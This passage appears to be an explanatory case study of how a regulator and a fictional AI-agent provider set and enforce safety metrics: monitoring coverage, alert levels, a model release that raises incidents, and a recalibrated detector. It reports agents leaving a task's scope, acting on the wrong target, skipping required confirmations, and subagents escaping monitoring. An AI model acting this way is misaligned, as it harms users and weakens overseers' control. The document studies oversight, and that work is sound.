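Tarnbrook's 22 unmonitored deployments handle only 0.3% of its agents' tasks, so coverage measured by tasks would already be 99.7%. A small gap can still be dangerous. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI put the unmonitored share of its internal agent traffic below 0.1%, but its monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR also found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed all calls by subagents, helpers that an agent starts.

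The Authority therefore asks Tarnbrook to start by connecting the monitor to deployments that have hacking tools or access to passwords. A deployment counts as monitored only if the monitor also covers its subagents.

### A new model breaches the alert level

Tarnbrook's agents carry out 3.33 million monitored tasks in every month of the agreement's first year, which keeps the sums simple. The year's confirmed events are:

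| Month | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19 | |
| February | 17 | |
| March | 22 | |
| April | 18 | |
| May | 34 | |
| June | 30 | |
| July | 15 | |
| August | 17 | |
| September | 19 | |
| October | 18 | 35 |
| November | 20 | 41 |
| December | 18 | 36 |

On 1 May, Tarnbrook moves all its customers to a new model. Tarnbrook records 34 events in May, above the 3 SD line of 33.4, so the graded response begins. The monitoring and audit teams have one working day to check the data. They find no change in the detector, the definition or the number of tasks, and a second reading confirms all 34 events. On 2 June the head of safety opens an investigation and informs the Authority.

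The investigators first sort the events by kind:

| Kind of event | Usual month | May |
|---|---|---|
| Left the scope of the task | 8 | 9 |
| Acted on the wrong target | 7 | 19 |
| Skipped a required confirmation | 5 | 6 |

Nearly all of the increase is in actions on the wrong target, which suggests a common cause. The investigators replay these tasks and find that the new model hands more work to subagents, which sometimes start in the previous task's folder. They confirm this on 18 June. On 21 June, Tarnbrook makes the agent ask before it changes anything in a folder the user has not named.

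June still ends with 30 events. That makes two consecutive months above the 2 SD line, which is a second breach. The Authority asks why Tarnbrook didn't return to the old model on 2 June, and Tarnbrook has no good answer. Returning to it would probably have prevented about ten events, so the agreement for the second year makes returning to the old model the default when a breach follows a new release.

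Releasing the new model to 5% of customers first would not have exposed the problem. Among those customers, Tarnbrook would have expected one event in a month at the old rate and 1.7 at the new one. Among half of its customers, it would have expected 10 and 17, which are far enough apart to raise suspicion.

Engineers have a fix ready by 1 August. For two months, Tarnbrook runs a randomly chosen half of its tasks, 3.33 million in all, without the extra confirmation. It agrees beforehand to drop the confirmation entirely if no more than 11 of these tasks involve an action on the wrong target. The agent has a 95% chance of passing if the fix has brought the expected number back to the usual seven, and about a 3% chance if the fix has done nothing. Eight such actions occur, so Tarnbrook drops the extra confirmation on 1 October. It also adds tasks with several open folders to its release tests,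 and the Authority closes the case.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar sequence of real events. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its earlier evaluations had not captured. It paused access, as Tarnbrook should have done in June, while it used the failures to build new evaluations and added monitoring of whole runs. It then restored limited access.

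### A better detector doubles the count

In October, Tarnbrook has an improved detector, which it runs alongside the old one on the same tasks for three months. Reviewers confirm the events that each detector finds. If Tarnbrook had switched to the new detector outright on 1 October, the count of 35 would have breached the alert level and started an investigation into an agent that had not changed.

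The old detector finds 56 events in the three months, close to the 60 expected from the baseline, so there is no sign that the agent has become worse. The new detector finds 112, including 54 of those 56. The best estimate is therefore that the new detector doubles the count, although with so few events the true ratio could be from about 1.7 to 2.4.

Tarnbrook restates its original baseline as 12 events per million tasks, or 40 a month, and the target becomes 10.8 per million. It has to recalculate the alert levels from the new baseline, which gives 46.3, 52.6 and 59.0 events a month. Doubling the old highest alert level would give 66.8, which is too high. All these figures are provisional until the new detector has run for a full year.

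The new count is bad news even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed, because the agent was probably overstepping its limits at least twice as often as Tarnbrook and the Authority believed when they signed the first agreement. The Authority should ask whether it would have accepted a baseline of 12, and Tarnbrook should notify the customers affected by the 58 events that only the new detector found.

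### The page they sign

Tarnbrook missed its first-year target. Measured with the old detector, it had 247 events, or 6.2 per million tasks. Tarnbrook asks to base the next target on this result, but a 10% cut from 6.2 would give 5.6, which is easier to meet than the target it just missed. The Authority insists on keeping the original baseline, restated for the new detector.

There were again no known cases of severe harm in 300 million conversations. However, only 200 million of these took place after the new model arrived in May, so the upper bound on the current model's rate of severe harm is 1 in 67 million conversations, which is weaker than the bound a year earlier. Monitoring now covers 246 of the 250 deployments.

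The agreement for the second year fits on one page. Its rows on breaches and targets follow the yes-or-no format of ICAO's training module.

| | Agent actions outside limits | Severe harm | Monitoring coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Leaving the task's scope, acting on the wrong target, or skipping a required confirmation | Death, hospital treatment, or a loss above $10 million to which the chatbot materially contributed | Deployments whose monitor sees every action, including those of subagents |
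| Measured per | Million monitored tasks | Conversation | All agent deployments |
| Last year's result | 6.2 (old detector) | No known cases | 98.4% |
| Alert level breached? | Yes, in May and June | No | None set |
| Target met? | No | None set | Yes |
| Baseline | 12 (new detector), or 40 events a month | None in 200 million with the current model; upper bound 1 in 67 million | 98.4% |
| Target for this year | 10.8 or lower | None | At least 98%, including every deployment with hacking tools or passwords |
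| Alert level | One month above 59.0 events, two in a row above 52.6, or three in a row above 46.3; adjusted monthly for usage | One confirmed case | None; monthly list of gaps |
| First response | Check the data within one working day; after a new release, return to the old model during the investigation | Restrict the function the same day; inform the Authority | Connect the monitor or stop the deployment by the agreed date |
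| Who decides | Head of safety | On-call staff, then the chief executive | Head of safety |
| Check on the count | Audit team rereads a monthly sample | Quarterly test with planted cases; search of complaints and court records | Authority compares the list with billing records |
| Review | Each January, and after any new model, detector or definition | The same | The same |
| Signed | Tarnbrook's chief executive and the Authority's director | The same | The same |

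### Questions for an outsider

Jorge Leite, who was in charge of quality and safety at the aircraft maintenance company TAP Maintenance & Engineering, gave the Flight Safety Foundation six tests for an indicator. It should be valid, reliable, sensitive, representative, resistant to bias and worth its cost. Tarnbrook's count of severe harm does worst on sensitivity, because it can't change until somebody has been badly hurt. An outsider could examine this agreement, or a real one, with these questions:

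1. Would two people who read the same logs and the written definition arrive at the same count?
2. Did the provider choose the denominator before it saw the results, and can outsiders see both the count and the exposure?
3. How often would a provider that had changed nothing meet the target by luck?
4. How large an increase would the alert level probably detect within three months, and how many false alarms a year would it cause?
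5. If there have been no cases of some harm, how high could the true rate still be, and has anyone tested whether the provider would notice a case?
6. Which activity does the monitoring leave out, and how much damage could an agent do there?
7. Has the provider changed a baseline, definition or detector, and did it measure the old and new versions side by side?
8. After the last breach, who decided what to do, how long did it take, and what evidence allowed a return to normal?
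9. Has the regulator ever rejected a figure that the provider proposed?
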